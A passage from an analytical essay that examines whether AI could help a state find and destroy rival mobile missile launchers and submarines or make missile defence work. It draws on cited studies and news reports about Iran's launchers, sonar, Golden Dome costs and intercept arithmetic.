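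The software can also overstate its accuracy. Fetter and Sankaran describe an experimental US Air Force program trained on a single missile seen at a slant. When testers showed it several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported 90 per cent success. That result became public in 2021 and recognition software has improved a great deal since, so it is weak evidence of how accurate today's best systems are. But developers still face the same mismatch between training and use, because they have to train on what a rival shows in peacetime and the rival can save its best countermeasures for a war.

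### AI for the side that hides

A rival can also use AI for deception. Fetter and Sankaran note that generative AI could produce false radio transmissions that listeners would struggle to tell from real ones. They think a state could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for each authentic one. Decoy vehicles would also increase the number of warheads an attacker needs. If China built ten convincing dummies for each of its 132 launchers, an attacker that aimed only two warheads at each of the 1,452 vehicles would need 2,904.

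Camouflage designed by AI could fool the recognition software. Researchers have shown that tiny changes to an image can make such software misclassify it, and that the same changes often fool other systems. An adversary could therefore build a substitute for the American software, find changes that fool it and try them on the real system without knowing how that system works. Developers have proposed many defences, and in 2020 one team defeated 13 of them. The team's work suggested that neither attackers nor defenders can count on success, but an adversary hiding its launchers needs only some of them to survive.

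Countries can disguise mobile missiles without AI. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile ICBM whose launcher looked like an ordinary articulated lorry. Even in the sharpest satellite photographs, it would have been indistinguishable from the hundreds of thousands of similar lorries on Soviet roads. A country could also use anti-satellite weapons to open gaps in satellite coverage, although doing so in a crisis would be provocative.

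### The hunt for Iran's launchers

Recent large-scale hunts for mobile launchers by Israel and the United States give some idea of what modern sensors can do. In the twelve-day war of June 2025, Israel destroyed about half of Iran's estimated 400 mobile launchers, according to a *Foreign Affairs* article by Grajewski and Panda, as relayed in Hvylya's *Foreign Affairs Details How Iran's Missile Launches Handed Israel a Strategic Advantage*. Israel and the United States attacked again in 2026. By early March, Iran had spread its launchers across the country and was hiding them in barns and thickets and under bridges, according to The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran's ballistic missile crews* (2026).

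The estimates of the damage in the 2026 conflict come from news reports that relay other outlets' reporting. The Express Tribune's *Iran's missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026), based on a Bloomberg report, gives the Israeli military's figure for mid-March. *Az USA szerint Irán rakétáinak csak harmadát sikerült biztosan megsemmisíteni* (2026), the Hungarian site 444's summary of a Reuters report, covers late March. The later figures come from two reports by the Israeli site Ynet. *Iran retains thousands of ballistic missiles despite war* relays the *Wall Street Journal*, and *Iran regained operational access to about 70% of missile launchers* relays the *New York Times*.

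| Date (2026) | Estimate of Iran's launchers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-March | About two-thirds destroyed, little changed by a further week of strikes | The Express Tribune |
| Late March | 70% destroyed | 444 |
| April, after 40 days of bombing | More than half destroyed, damaged or trapped underground (US and Israeli officials); about two-thirds out of service (Israeli officials) | Ynet |
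| Early May | About 70% still in Iran's hands | Ynet |

Part of the difference comes from what the officials counted. US forces often sealed the entrances of underground sites instead of destroying the sites, partly because they were short of bunker-busting bombs. Iran could then dig launchers out, and by May it had regained access to about 90 per cent of its underground missile facilities. Analysts also struggled to count the missiles. In late March US intelligence could confirm the destruction of only about a third of them. By November it estimated, with low confidence, that 1,500 to 2,500 remained, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026).

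The campaign did suppress the launchers it failed to destroy. In late March, a Pentagon official said Iranian missile and drone attacks had fallen by about 90 per cent since the start of the war, 444 reported. That was a large success for Israeli cities, but the same campaign would have failed against a nuclear force, because even losses of 70 per cent, the highest estimate, would leave about 40 of China's 132 launchers intact.

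Launchers were also easier to find and hit in Iran than they would be in China or Russia. *Shallow Ramparts* (2025), the Foreign Policy Research Institute's study of the 2025 war, explains that Iran's weak air defences let Israeli aircraft hit launchers as they came out of their underground bases. Drones can watch a road for hours and strike within minutes, which satellites and distant missiles cannot do. China has about six times Iran's land area and much stronger air defences.

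Iran's missiles carried conventional warheads, so its crews had to keep coming out to fire, and every launch showed where they were. A launcher with a nuclear missile needs to fire only once. The attackers in Iran could also miss a launcher, search again and return the next day. Grajewski and Panda describe Iran's earlier launches as live-fire training for its enemies. Fetter and Sankaran note that an attacker has little chance to learn from such launches before a nuclear war.

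A nuclear attacker, however, could succeed with a much rougher idea of a launcher's position, because a nuclear warhead does not have to land on the launcher. Some analysts also see a warning for Beijing in Israel's 2025 campaign, which combined intelligence, covert action and air power. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that China's forces are more vulnerable to a disarming strike than the number of its weapons suggests, partly because China has concentrated on building silos.

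### Striking before the launchers disperse

An attacker could avoid most of the tracking problem by striking before mobile launchers disperse. Pimpale, a blogger who thinks AI could make a disarming strike feasible, notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime. In a surprise attack, they would be fixed targets. But an American president is far more likely to consider such an attack during a war or a severe crisis, when many of the launchers would probably have dispersed.

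AI might help most in the hours just before launchers leave their garrisons. Garrisons are in known places and have few exits, so software could watch them for signs of departure without searching a whole country. Fetter and Sankaran warn that the ability to see a rival preparing to disperse its launchers could create an apparent opportunity to attack, even if nobody can track them afterwards.

A rival can narrow that window by keeping some launchers out at all times. In 2007 Li proposed that China occasionally move a few missiles in peacetime, choosing cloudy weather and routes that satellites cover poorly, and hide them at new sites. The warheads would stay in storage until small vehicles delivered them when needed. Storing the warheads separately would reduce the risk of accidents and theft, but if a strike destroyed the storage sites before the warheads left, China could not arm the hidden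 launchers. China could avoid that danger by sending the launchers out with their warheads, but that would put nuclear weapons on its roads in peacetime.

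## Can AI find submarines?

An attacker that located every Chinese mobile launcher would still face China's missile submarines. Satellites can photograph a submarine in port, but once it dives, the attacker has to find it at sea. Each Chinese submarine the attacker misses still has about 12 warheads.

### Light, radar and sound

Seawater absorbs radar waves almost at the surface and scatters light, so the satellite sensors that watch roads are of little use against a submerged submarine. Tom Stefanick, who has researched undersea warfare since 1985, reviews other detection methods in *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025) and expects Chinese, Russian and American submarines to remain able to retaliate for at least 20 years. A satellite could shine a laser into the water and look for a reflection, but cloud cover over the Taiwan Strait ranges from 50 to nearly 80 per cent, and any object ten metres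 across would look like a submarine to the laser system. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the pattern that a submarine's wake makes on the surface, but the pattern fades when the submarine moves slowly at depth.

A submarine's steel hull also distorts the Earth's magnetic field. Existing sensors can detect this from about a kilometre away, and some developers of quantum sensors claim a range of six kilometres. The distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, so at six kilometres it would be 216 times weaker than at one. Stefanick expects decoys could easily fool a sensor sensitive enough to detect it.

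Sound travels much farther through seawater than light or radio waves do, so navies hunt submarines mainly with sonar. Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, but a submarine can hear the pulse from well beyond the distance at which the echo would reveal it, and move away. Passive sonar only listens, so it doesn't reveal the hunter, but it works less well as submarines get quieter. Stefanick cites the 2009 collision of a British and a French missile submarine in the Atlantic as an example of how hard submarines are to hear even at close range.

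Background noise also makes submarines harder to hear. In the deep South China Sea, noise levels can differ by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. In the Barents Sea, where Russian submarines patrol, growing ship traffic has recently raised them about tenfold per decade. Warming water also changes how sound travels, and *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) reports that this is shortening detection ranges in most of the areas it covers.

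### What machine learning adds to sonar

A passive sonar is a long row of underwater microphones. Software compares when a sound reaches each microphone to work out its direction. It then separates the sound into frequencies, because a submarine's machinery produces steady tones while its propeller and the water flowing past the hull produce a broad hiss. The software must determine, for every direction and frequency, whether the sound comes from a submarine or only the sea.

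If engineers set the detection threshold too high, the software misses faint submarines, but if they set it too low, it produces more false alarms than the crew can investigate. During a search, the software may have to decide millions of times an hour whether a signal is a submarine. At a million decisions an hour, a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 would give the crew ten false contacts to investigate every hour.

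Machine learning can improve this trade-off, because a trained algorithm is better than older software at telling a submarine's tones from a trawler's. The American, British and Australian navies see AI as a way to combine data from many sensors, according to Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea* (2024). Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think-tank, argued that submarine hunters already have plenty of good sensors, and that the difficulty is sorting more data, and messier data, than a human mind can manage.

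The most thorough recent assessment of whether new technology could expose missile submarines to a disarming strike is Eli Sanchez's *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (*International Security*, 2026). Sanchez examined quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar would improve detection. He called that improvement evolutionary rather than revolutionary, and thought a threat to missile submarines was highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades.

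Stefanick's account of signal processing helps explain why the gain would be gradual. An algorithm can use only the information in the sound that reaches the microphones. To gather more, a navy needs a longer row of microphones or more listening time, and the shifting sea limits the benefit of both. Published detection algorithms still do worse as the signal weakens against the noise. The most successful combine neural networks with models of ocean physics.

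Doubling the detection range would also be hard. Sound weakens at least in proportion to distance, and in deep water roughly with the square of distance, so an algorithm would have to recognise signals two to four times fainter, or fainter still where the seabed absorbs sound. Sanchez's forecast covers only known ways of sensing a submarine, so it would no longer hold if general-purpose AI discovered a new one.

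### Cables and drones

Some engineers expect much faster progress. An article published by City St George's, a university in London, describes a technique that turns the optical fibres in ordinary internet cables into vibration sensors. In principle, a single cable across an ocean could detect the pressure waves of a submarine passing over it. Cheap drone ships carrying sonar and magnetic sensors would then continue the search. Asia Times reported that David Stupples, an engineer at the university, thinks such systems could make the oceans transparent by the mid-2030s.

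A cable would detect a submarine only as the submarine crossed it. A submarine moving at 10 km/h could be anywhere within about 180,000 square kilometres a day later, so something would have to start following it almost at once. Underwater drones are the obvious candidates. Stefanick assumes that each drone follows the submarine until its energy runs low and then signals another to take over. If drones can signal one another over 10 kilometres, he calculates that covering 10 million square kilometres of American patrol area would take about 100,000 of them, plus more in transit or under repair.

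Stefanick's assumptions about endurance may already be out of date. In *China's Undersea Strategy*, testimony to a US congressional commission, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) says Chinese engineers are testing two designs of underwater drone about 40 metres long, with a claimed range of 18,500 kilometres. But the number of drones in Stefanick's calculation depends on how far they can signal, and he thinks even 10 kilometres is optimistic because a drone would need a loud transmitter that the submarine might hear.

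### Searching three million square kilometres

American missile submarines rely mostly on the size of the open ocean for protection. Russian and Chinese ones stay closer to home, in areas analysts call bastions, where aircraft, warships and shore-based air defences can defend them. Russia uses the Barents and Kara seas in the north and the Sea of Okhotsk in the Pacific. China probably uses parts of the South China Sea, the East China Sea, the Yellow Sea and the shallow Bohai Gulf. Stefanick estimates each country's total bastion area at about 3 million square kilometres.

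The main threat to these submarines is the American attack submarine, a nuclear-powered vessel that hunts ships and other submarines. How well it could search a bastion depends on how far away it can hear its target, a figure that Snyder and Pelopidas said was missing from Lieber and Press's argument. Stefanick cites a 2021 Chinese study of how far away American equipment could hear Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, near Okinawa. It estimates that a large seabed array would hear a slow submarine from 5 to 63 kilometres away, and an array towed by a ship from 1 to 6 kilometres. Fast submarines are much louder, and the towed array might hear one from as far as 49 kilometres away.

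Stefanick assumes a range of 10 kilometres. In his example five missile submarines are at sea, each in its own area of 600,000 square kilometres, and two American attack submarines search each area at 10 km/h. They know the boundaries, have no false alarms and meet no resistance. They would sweep an area once in 63 days and would then be certain to have found a stationary submarine. A moving one can enter water that they have already searched, so the chance of finding it rises more slowly:

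chance of finding it = 1 − e^(−search time ÷ time to sweep the area once)

The table applies this formula to Stefanick's 10-kilometre case and to three other ranges.

| Detection range | Time to sweep an area once | Time for a 95% chance of finding one submarine | Chance of finding all five within 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 125 days | 374 days | under 1% |
| 10 km | 63 days | 187 days | 9% |
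| 20 km | 31 days | 94 days | 45% |
| 40 km | 16 days | 47 days | 90% |

Better sonar software would therefore matter a lot if it could double or quadruple the detection range. Even then, the search would take weeks, and the hunters would have to keep following each submarine they found until they had found them all. Stationing ten attack submarines in Chinese waters and ten in Russian waters would also occupy 20 of the roughly 50 in the US fleet, during a war in which the navy would want them to sink ships and protect aircraft carriers.

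The defender would be searching too. If Chinese sensors were three times as likely as the American submarine to detect their target in any given hour, they would find the American submarine first three times out of four. A Chinese missile submarine could also lead a pursuer past seabed sensors, a tactic that Cold War analysts called delousing. Mines and decoys would slow the hunters further. Russia's Rubin design bureau advertises an underwater drone, Surrogat, that can mislead pursuers by imitating a submarine.

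Stefanick's main argument is that most improvements in sensing, including AI, should help the defender sooner and at lower cost than the hunter, because the defender operates close to home. It can use loud active sonar, recharge drones from shore and record the background noise of its own waters for years, which gives its algorithms better training data. A hunter far from home has to stay quiet and carry its own power.

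### How the US Navy followed Soviet submarines

An attacker can avoid much of the search by following each missile submarine from the moment it leaves port, as the United States did in the Cold War. According to the Submarine Force Museum's *Cold War Cat and Mouse Part I*, reconnaissance satellites and radio intercepts showed that a Soviet submarine was preparing to sail. Seabed microphones off Norway and between Greenland, Iceland and Britain then detected it and guided an American attack submarine towards it. In March 1978, according to the museum, the USS Batfish intercepted a Soviet missile submarine in the Norwegian Sea while towing a sonar array 1,100 feet long.

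In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), the political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Green used such cases to challenge the belief that a secure second strike is easy to build. They concluded that second-strike forces had been far more vulnerable than most analysts would admit. David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, recalled that his staff "could do a body count" of Soviet missile submarines and had attack submarines following those at sea. Lieber and Press relied on the same history.

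How complete the tracking was remains uncertain. In a largely admiring review (*Article Review 41*), Ross (2015) noted how often Long and Green relied on words such as "likely", "suggestive" and "could have". They were working from partly declassified records, and Jeremiah was recalling an operation he had run himself.

A great power's submarines have been vulnerable before, but the conditions were unusual. American attack submarines were much quieter than their targets and could outpace them without being heard. Speed matters because passive sonar gives only the direction of a sound, so the pursuer has to manoeuvre to work out the distance. The United States also had 96 attack submarines in 1985, nearly twice as many as now. Stefanick thinks the US Navy is very unlikely to regain such an advantage over Russia or China.

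The Soviet navy also adapted, keeping its missile submarines in bastions in the later Cold War. *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985*, a 1986 Center for Naval Analyses memorandum, concluded that American statements since 1970 would have led any reasonable analyst to expect attacks on those submarines. Cote (2019) wrote that fears of transparent oceans have recurred for decades and have been unfounded, "at least from a US perspective". American submarines stayed hidden from the technology that exposed Soviet ones because they were quieter and had easier access to the open ocean.

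### Are China's submarines exposed today?

Sanchez's conclusion applies to submarine forces that are survivable now, and China's may not be. In 2009 the US Office of Naval Intelligence rated China's Type 094, the class that still makes up its missile submarine fleet, as easier to detect than Russia's Cold War-era Akula submarines. Horowitz writes that the Chinese navy's internal documents describe its crewed submarines as highly vulnerable to American surveillance. Andrew Erickson of the US Naval War College expects the next class, the Type 096, to be China's first truly survivable missile submarine, and cites a Pentagon estimate that it will enter service in the late 2020s or early 2030s (Erickson 2026).

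Other evidence suggests that the Type 094 is harder to find than this implies. According to Chinese sources, it is about as quiet as older American attack submarines, and China has improved the design since 2009. James Fanell, a retired US naval intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that the submarines were not loud enough for the US Navy to be confident of finding them after a crisis began. He concluded that the United States would have to follow each one from the start of every patrol.

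Geography used to make China's submarines easier to find. They can reach the Pacific only through a few straits, where the United States and Japan have sensors. *Chinese Submarine Warfare*, a RUSI commentary by Black and Kaushal, says that the Bashi Channel, between Taiwan and the Philippines, is the only exit deep enough. China's older submarine missile would have had to be fired from north and east of Hawaii to hit the American east coast. The newer JL-3 flies about 10,000 kilometres, so submarines carrying it can threaten parts of the United States without passing through the straits.

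Staying in home waters limits which targets China's submarines can hit. Black and Kaushal write that the JL-3 missile can reach Hawaii and Alaska from the South China Sea, but that a submarine would have to move north towards the Bohai Gulf to hit much of the American west coast. That area is smaller and shallower, so an attacker could search it faster, but China could also defend it more easily.

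The US Navy could probably follow some Chinese missile submarines today, particularly any that tried to reach the open Pacific. To follow all of them, it would need enough attack submarines outside Chinese ports before a crisis. AI might help by detecting signs in satellite images that a submarine is preparing to sail. Sinking them all would remove at most 72 of China's estimated 601 warheads. Russian submarines are harder to follow. Stefanick infers from American and Russian comparisons that Russia's newest missile submarines may be nearly as quiet as American ones.

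### China's sensors and the American fleet

China is building its own undersea surveillance network. Horowitz describes a plan called Transparent Ocean, with five layers: seabed sensors, relay buoys, ships and aircraft, satellites, and AI software that would combine their data. Much of it is still in research and prototyping, and he thinks the difficulty of communicating under water makes a transparent ocean unlikely. Some of the equipment is already at sea, and Erickson reports that Chinese shipyards have launched seven ocean surveillance ships of a new class since 2017. He thinks Chinese detection is improving inside the first island chain but is much weaker beyond it. He also doubts that the Chinese navy can combine intelligence from so many sources in real time.

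The boldest claim comes from engineers at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute, who reported in August 2025 that an AI system had found its target submarine about 95 per cent of the time, even when the submarine zigzagged or released decoys (DW, *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?*, 2025). The system combines readings from sonar buoys and underwater microphones with data on water temperature and salinity. Chen also reported the result in the South China Morning Post (*AI could cut a submarine’s survival chance to 5%*).

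All of those successes were in computer simulations. Black and Kaushal note that the simulated hunters had several layers of linked sensors and presumably needed detailed data on the target's noise. They think the method would work mainly in waters that China already controls or in narrow straits. Paul Schmitt, affiliated with the US Naval War College, told DW that AI could make submarine hunting more successful but that a fully networked system seemed optimistic for now.

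Even a working system of this kind would pose little threat to American missile submarines, which patrol far outside Chinese waters, but it would endanger the American attack submarines that have to enter those waters to follow Chinese missile submarines. The more China spends on finding submarines near its coast, the harder it becomes for the United States to disarm China at sea.

A method of finding submarines that worked in every ocean would be far more dangerous, and the United States would have more to lose than Russia or China because it relies more heavily on submarines. China or Russia would have to build sensors and communications covering tens of millions of square kilometres to use such a method against American submarines. Stefanick expects the United States would see the system being built and could prepare jamming and decoys well in advance.

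## Can AI make missile defence work or silence a rival's command system?

An attacker that missed some launchers or a submarine could still try to shoot down the surviving missiles in flight, or stop the launch order from reaching their crews.

### From launch to impact

A long-range missile's flight has three phases. In the boost phase, the engines burn for about three to five minutes and give off so much heat that satellites can easily detect them. In the midcourse phase, which takes up most of the flight, the missile releases its warheads, often with decoys, and they coast through space. In the terminal phase, the warheads fall back through the atmosphere, which takes about a minute.

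The best time to hit a missile is during boost, when one interceptor could destroy every warhead on board. But the interceptor has to start within several hundred kilometres of the missile, so stopping missiles launched deep inside Russia or China would require firing from orbit. In the terminal phase, air resistance slows light decoys and makes the warheads easier to pick out, but an interceptor fired that late can protect only a small area.

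The midcourse phase gives the defender the most time, and American homeland defence relies on it. But space has no air, so a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. Radars and infrared sensors pick up a group of objects, and the defender must work out which are dangerous. Attackers can make decoys look like warheads, or warheads look like decoys. A defender who cannot tell them apart has to guess or shoot at everything.

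Only one US system, Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD), covers the whole country against long-range missiles. It has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, each of which releases a "kill vehicle" that steers itself into the warhead. Pimpale gives each interceptor a 55 per cent chance of success. The Department of Defense's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2018) supports that figure, listing 10 hits in 18 attempts from 1999 onwards. The Pentagon has run too few tests since 2018 to change the rate much.

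The rate in a war could well be lower. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington group that opposes space-based missile defence, calls the tests highly scripted. *Ground-Based Intercept (GBI) Intercept Tests* (Lewis and Grego, 2021) lists one to three balloons as decoys in each of the four successful tests from October 1999 to March 2002. Better recognition of warheads would not have prevented five of the eight failures, in which the interceptor never launched or the kill vehicle did not separate from its booster.

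The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a review by physicists and engineers, concluded that over the next 15 years the Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) system could reliably stop only the simplest attacks by a few unsophisticated missiles. This conclusion is quoted in a conference abstract, *The "Golden Dome"*.

### What 44 interceptors can stop

Because each interceptor often misses, the defender would fire several at each warhead. If the misses are independent, the average number of warheads that get through is:

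warheads getting through = warheads × (1 − success rate)^(interceptors per warhead)

With four interceptors per warhead, 44 interceptors cover 11 warheads. If each interceptor has a 45 per cent chance of missing, a warhead has a 4.1 per cent chance of surviving all four, so on average 0.45 of a warhead gets through. There is about a 37 per cent chance that at least one city-destroying warhead gets through.

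Against 100 warheads, the same tactic would leave 89 with nothing fired at them. The defender would do better to fire one interceptor at each of 44 warheads, which would destroy about 24 and let 76 through. The table shows how these results would change with more effective interceptors.

| Success rate of each interceptor | 11 warheads, four interceptors each: average getting through | 100 warheads, one interceptor at each of 44: average getting through |
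|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.45 | 76 |
| 80% | 0.02 | 65 |
| 90% | 0.001 | 60 |
| 100% | 0 | 56 |

If software made every interceptor hit its target, the defence would stop every warhead in an 11-warhead attack instead of letting some through, but 56 warheads in a 100-warhead attack would still arrive.

The figures for 11 warheads are also optimistic, because the four interceptors fired at each warhead share a design and would probably rely on the same sensors. If there were a 10 per cent chance, for each warhead, that the system sent all four after a decoy, the average number of warheads getting through would rise from 0.45 to about 1.5. Firing more interceptors at the same decoy would not reduce that number much.

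If a disarming strike destroyed 95 per cent of the estimated 601 warheads for China's launchers, 30 would be left. The United States could fire one of its 44 interceptors at each of these and a second at 14 of them, and about ten warheads would get through. Firing four interceptors at each warhead would take 120.

### What better software would add

AI could help the defender distinguish warheads from decoys. Collins (2026), the director of the US Missile Defense Agency, told Congress that the Space Force had accepted a new radar in Alaska for this purpose, and that his agency would launch two prototype satellites in 2029 to track missiles and pick out the warheads. Algorithms could compare how each object moves, cools and reflects radar, and could combine evidence from many sensors faster than a crew can. But as with mobile launchers, engineers could not train the software on decoys that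 a rival was saving for a war, so they would have to rely mostly on American test targets.

Assigning interceptors is a more promising use. A defender that fires one interceptor, checks whether it hit and fires again only after a miss wastes far fewer than one that fires four at once. With a 55 per cent success rate and a limit of four shots, it would use about 1.7 interceptors per warhead on average, so 44 interceptors could cover about 25 warheads instead of 11. The defender must fit up to four launches and three checks into a flight of about half an hour, so quick software and good sensors would help. The extra coverage would be a real gain against North Korea but a minor one against Russia. Collins said his agency was adding AI to the whole chain from sensors to interceptors, above all to allocate weapons during large raids.

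Collins also cited the defence of Israel and the Gulf states against Iranian missiles as proof that linked systems work. Iran fired more than 200 ballistic missiles in one attack in October 2024, and the United States has used hundreds of interceptors from THAAD, a system for shorter-range missiles. That experience shows that software can coordinate several kinds of interceptor in a large battle. But Iran's missiles are slower than ICBMs, and they carried conventional warheads, so Israel could accept that some would land.

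### Interceptors in orbit

A defence that intercepted missiles during boost would avoid most decoys. But an interceptor in low orbit circles the Earth about every 90 minutes and spends only a few of those minutes near any one launch site, so most interceptors are out of reach at any moment.

The most detailed recent public calculation comes from Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*. They start from the time available. A missile of the DF-31 type, which China has probably put in its new silos, may burn for about 190 seconds. The defender needs some of that time to detect the launch, judge the threat and release an interceptor. What remains, multiplied by the interceptor's speed, is the distance the interceptor can cover:

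reach = speed × (burn time − release time)

interceptors in orbit ≈ missiles × area under the orbits ÷ (π × reach²)

The table applies this to Hami, a field of 110 Chinese silos. It adds the field's 25-kilometre radius to the interceptors' reach. It assumes that the interceptors fly at 4 kilometres per second, the speed Stein and colleagues think most feasible, and that their orbits pass over about two-thirds of the Earth's surface. It allows one interceptor per missile, so firing two at each would double the numbers.

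| Release time | Missile burns for 190 seconds | Missile burns for 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds | 33,000 | 200,000 |
| 30 seconds | 27,000 | 130,000 |
| 15 seconds | 23,000 | 90,000 |

AI would mainly affect the release time, which automated detection and command might cut from 45 seconds to 15. That would reduce the number of interceptors needed against today's missiles by about 30 per cent. Stein and colleagues warn that a 15-second release would leave people almost no time to decide, and that the system might fire at a peaceful space launch. AI could also keep track of thousands of satellites, cover gaps left by failed ones and decide which should fire.

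A rival can make interception harder by building missiles that burn out faster. The American physicist Richard Garwin estimated in 1990 that a solid-fuel missile could burn out in 100 seconds if it were only 5 per cent heavier. Such a missile would force the defender to put four to six times as many interceptors in orbit. China would need years to replace its missiles, but the United States would also need years to build the interceptor constellation.

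An interceptor that hits the bus, the stage that carries the warheads, after it has begun to release them stops only those still on board. Stein and colleagues add that an early hit may destroy the booster but leave the warheads intact, and they would then fall short of the target, possibly on an allied country.

### Golden Dome and its price

The Trump administration intends to build such a system. President Trump's executive order of January 2025 called for a national shield, now known as Golden Dome, with interceptors in space, on land and at sea. Guetlein (2026), the general who runs the programme, told a Senate subcommittee in April that it would cost about $185 billion through 2035 and that Congress had so far appropriated about $22.9 billion. He described layers of defence that can work independently, so the Pentagon can replace one without rebuilding the rest.

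Much about the design remains secret. At a Senate hearing on 29 September, Senator Angus King still could not find out what the system would protect, according to MeriTalk's *Sen King*. Witnesses suggested that the Pentagon might build it in stages and defend some places better than others.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) therefore priced its own design for a system that would meet the terms of the executive order, at about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Secrecy Poses Challenge for Estimating Costs* says the design includes three ground sites with 60 long-range interceptors each, and that CBO had in mind a large attack from North Korea or a modest one from Russia or China.

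Most of the money for Golden Dome would go on 7,800 interceptors in orbit. The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, which quotes the CBO report, puts their total cost at $743 billion, with each satellite costing about $22 million. Air resistance brings the satellites down after about five years, so the United States would have to build some 30,000 to keep 7,800 in orbit for 20 years. The 7,800 could engage ten ICBMs at once, and CBO concluded that Russia or China could overwhelm the system with the forces they have now.

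Some estimates for the space layer are lower. *What Can 24 Satellites Do for U.S. Missile Defense?* (2018), a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites 2011 estimates by the Institute for Defense Analyses of about $26 billion over 20 years for 24 satellites and about $282 billion for 960. CSIS pointed out that 24 satellites could not work during boost, because they would leave Korea uncovered more than 75 per cent of the time and North Korea could predict the gaps. They could attempt some midcourse interceptions, but would then face the decoy problem again.

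Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Missing the Mark* (2026) cites an estimate of $3.6 trillion for an expansive Golden Dome and another of more than $6 trillion for a robust space layer alone. Defense One (2026) reports that the Congressional Budget Office's total would fall to $448 billion without the space-based interceptors.

| Estimate | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Guetlein | The Pentagon's own design, through 2035 | $185 billion |
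| CBO | A system that meets the executive order, 20 years | $1.2 trillion |
| CBO, reported by Defense One | The same without interceptors in space | $448 billion |
| CSIS, from a 2011 estimate | 24 satellites, 20 years | $26 billion |
| CSIS, from a 2011 estimate | 960 satellites, 20 years | $282 billion |
| Taxpayers for Common Sense | An expansive system, 20 years | $3.6 trillion |

The estimates differ mostly because they cover different systems. David Mosher of CBO told the September hearing that his office had not estimated the cost of the Pentagon's design. The estimates do suggest that satellites are getting cheaper. Keeping one in orbit for 20 years works out at about $294 million in the 2011 estimate for 960 satellites and about $95 million in CBO's, although the two designs differ.

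Guetlein rejects CBO's figure. He told Breaking Defense (2026) that the space layer was "an economics and scalability problem", not a physics problem, and that he expected the 12 companies working on it to find an answer. He is right that physics allows an interceptor to hit a rising missile, but the physics of orbits also determines how many interceptors the United States needs, and that number drives the cost. Guetlein expects a solution, but he told Congress in April that the Pentagon would not produce the space interceptors unless they proved affordable and scalable, Aviation Week reported.

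### Why adding warheads has been cheaper

When missile defences threaten a country's ability to retaliate, it can build more warheads, and the defender must then build more interceptors. The side that pays less for each addition can keep building for longer. Acton and Panda argue that missile defence has always cost more than the warheads it must stop, because the United States has needed several interceptors for each warhead. They expect Golden Dome to prompt Chinese and Russian build-ups before it seriously weakens either arsenal.

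Stein and colleagues put the price of one recent GMD kill vehicle at about $60 million in today's money. At four per warhead, each warhead China added would cost the United States $240 million in kill vehicles, not counting the rockets that carry them. If AI raised the success rate from 55 to 80 per cent, two interceptors would be as effective as four, and the cost would fall to $120 million. At 96 per cent, one would be enough. Better accuracy could therefore cut the cost by a factor of four at most, and any further saving would have to come from cheaper interceptors. Decoys that the defender could not recognise would raise the cost again. If each of 11 warheads came with three such decoys, 44 interceptors would be enough for only one shot at each object. At a 55 per cent success rate, an average of about five warheads would then get through, instead of 0.45 without decoys.

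The cost exchange is worse for the defender in space, at least against missiles launched together. CBO's space-based layer costs about $74 billion over 20 years for each ICBM it could engage at once, and an extra missile would cost China well under 1 per cent of that. This comparison slightly understates the value of the defence, since fresh interceptors would keep coming into range and a single hit during boost could destroy as many as ten warheads. An attacker could counter the first advantage by launching many missiles at once, and the second by putting one warhead on each missile.

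Guetlein accepts that the United States cannot keep firing interceptors that cost millions of dollars at cheaper weapons, and says the programme is investing in technology to reverse this cost disadvantage. Pimpale, the most optimistic, thinks AI could automate most of the research, design and integration work and cut unit costs by orders of magnitude. A superpower could then afford thousands of cheap ground-based interceptors and about 100,000 in space.

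At CBO's price, 100,000 satellites would cost $2.2 trillion, and replacing a fifth of them every year would cost another $440 billion annually. If the price fell to $2 million each, replacement would cost $40 billion a year, which the United States could afford. Communication satellites have become cheaper by much more than this elevenfold reduction since the 1990s, but interceptor prices may not fall as far because each interceptor needs a rocket and fuel. CBO's assumptions allow up to about $1.1 million per satellite for launch, so a $2 million satellite would have to be much lighter than CBO assumes, or launches would have to become even cheaper. Stein and colleagues used $1.3 million per interceptor, excluding launch, and called this the extreme low end.

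The cheap constellation would also have to intercept the rival's current missiles. In the calculation for Hami, 100,000 interceptors with a 30-second release time would provide more than three shots at each missile that burns for 190 seconds, but less than one at each missile that burns for 100 seconds. The same satellites would have to cover other silo fields and mobile launchers too.

To make missile defence work, AI would have to cut the price of interceptors faster than it cut the price of a rival's missiles, decoys and anti-satellite weapons. A 1990 Lawrence Livermore study, cited by Stein and colleagues, estimated a cost ratio of about 40 to one in favour of small ground-launched missiles attacking undefended interceptors in orbit. China's and Russia's present anti-satellite weapons are probably much more expensive than those in the study, but a rival would only need to make a gap in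 the constellation of interceptors.

### Orders that have to get through

An attacker that kept the order to fire from reaching missile crews would not have to find or shoot down their missiles, at least while the crews were cut off. Acton and Panda write that new technology may threaten American command systems even more than American nuclear forces, so the United States also has reason to worry about this kind of attack.

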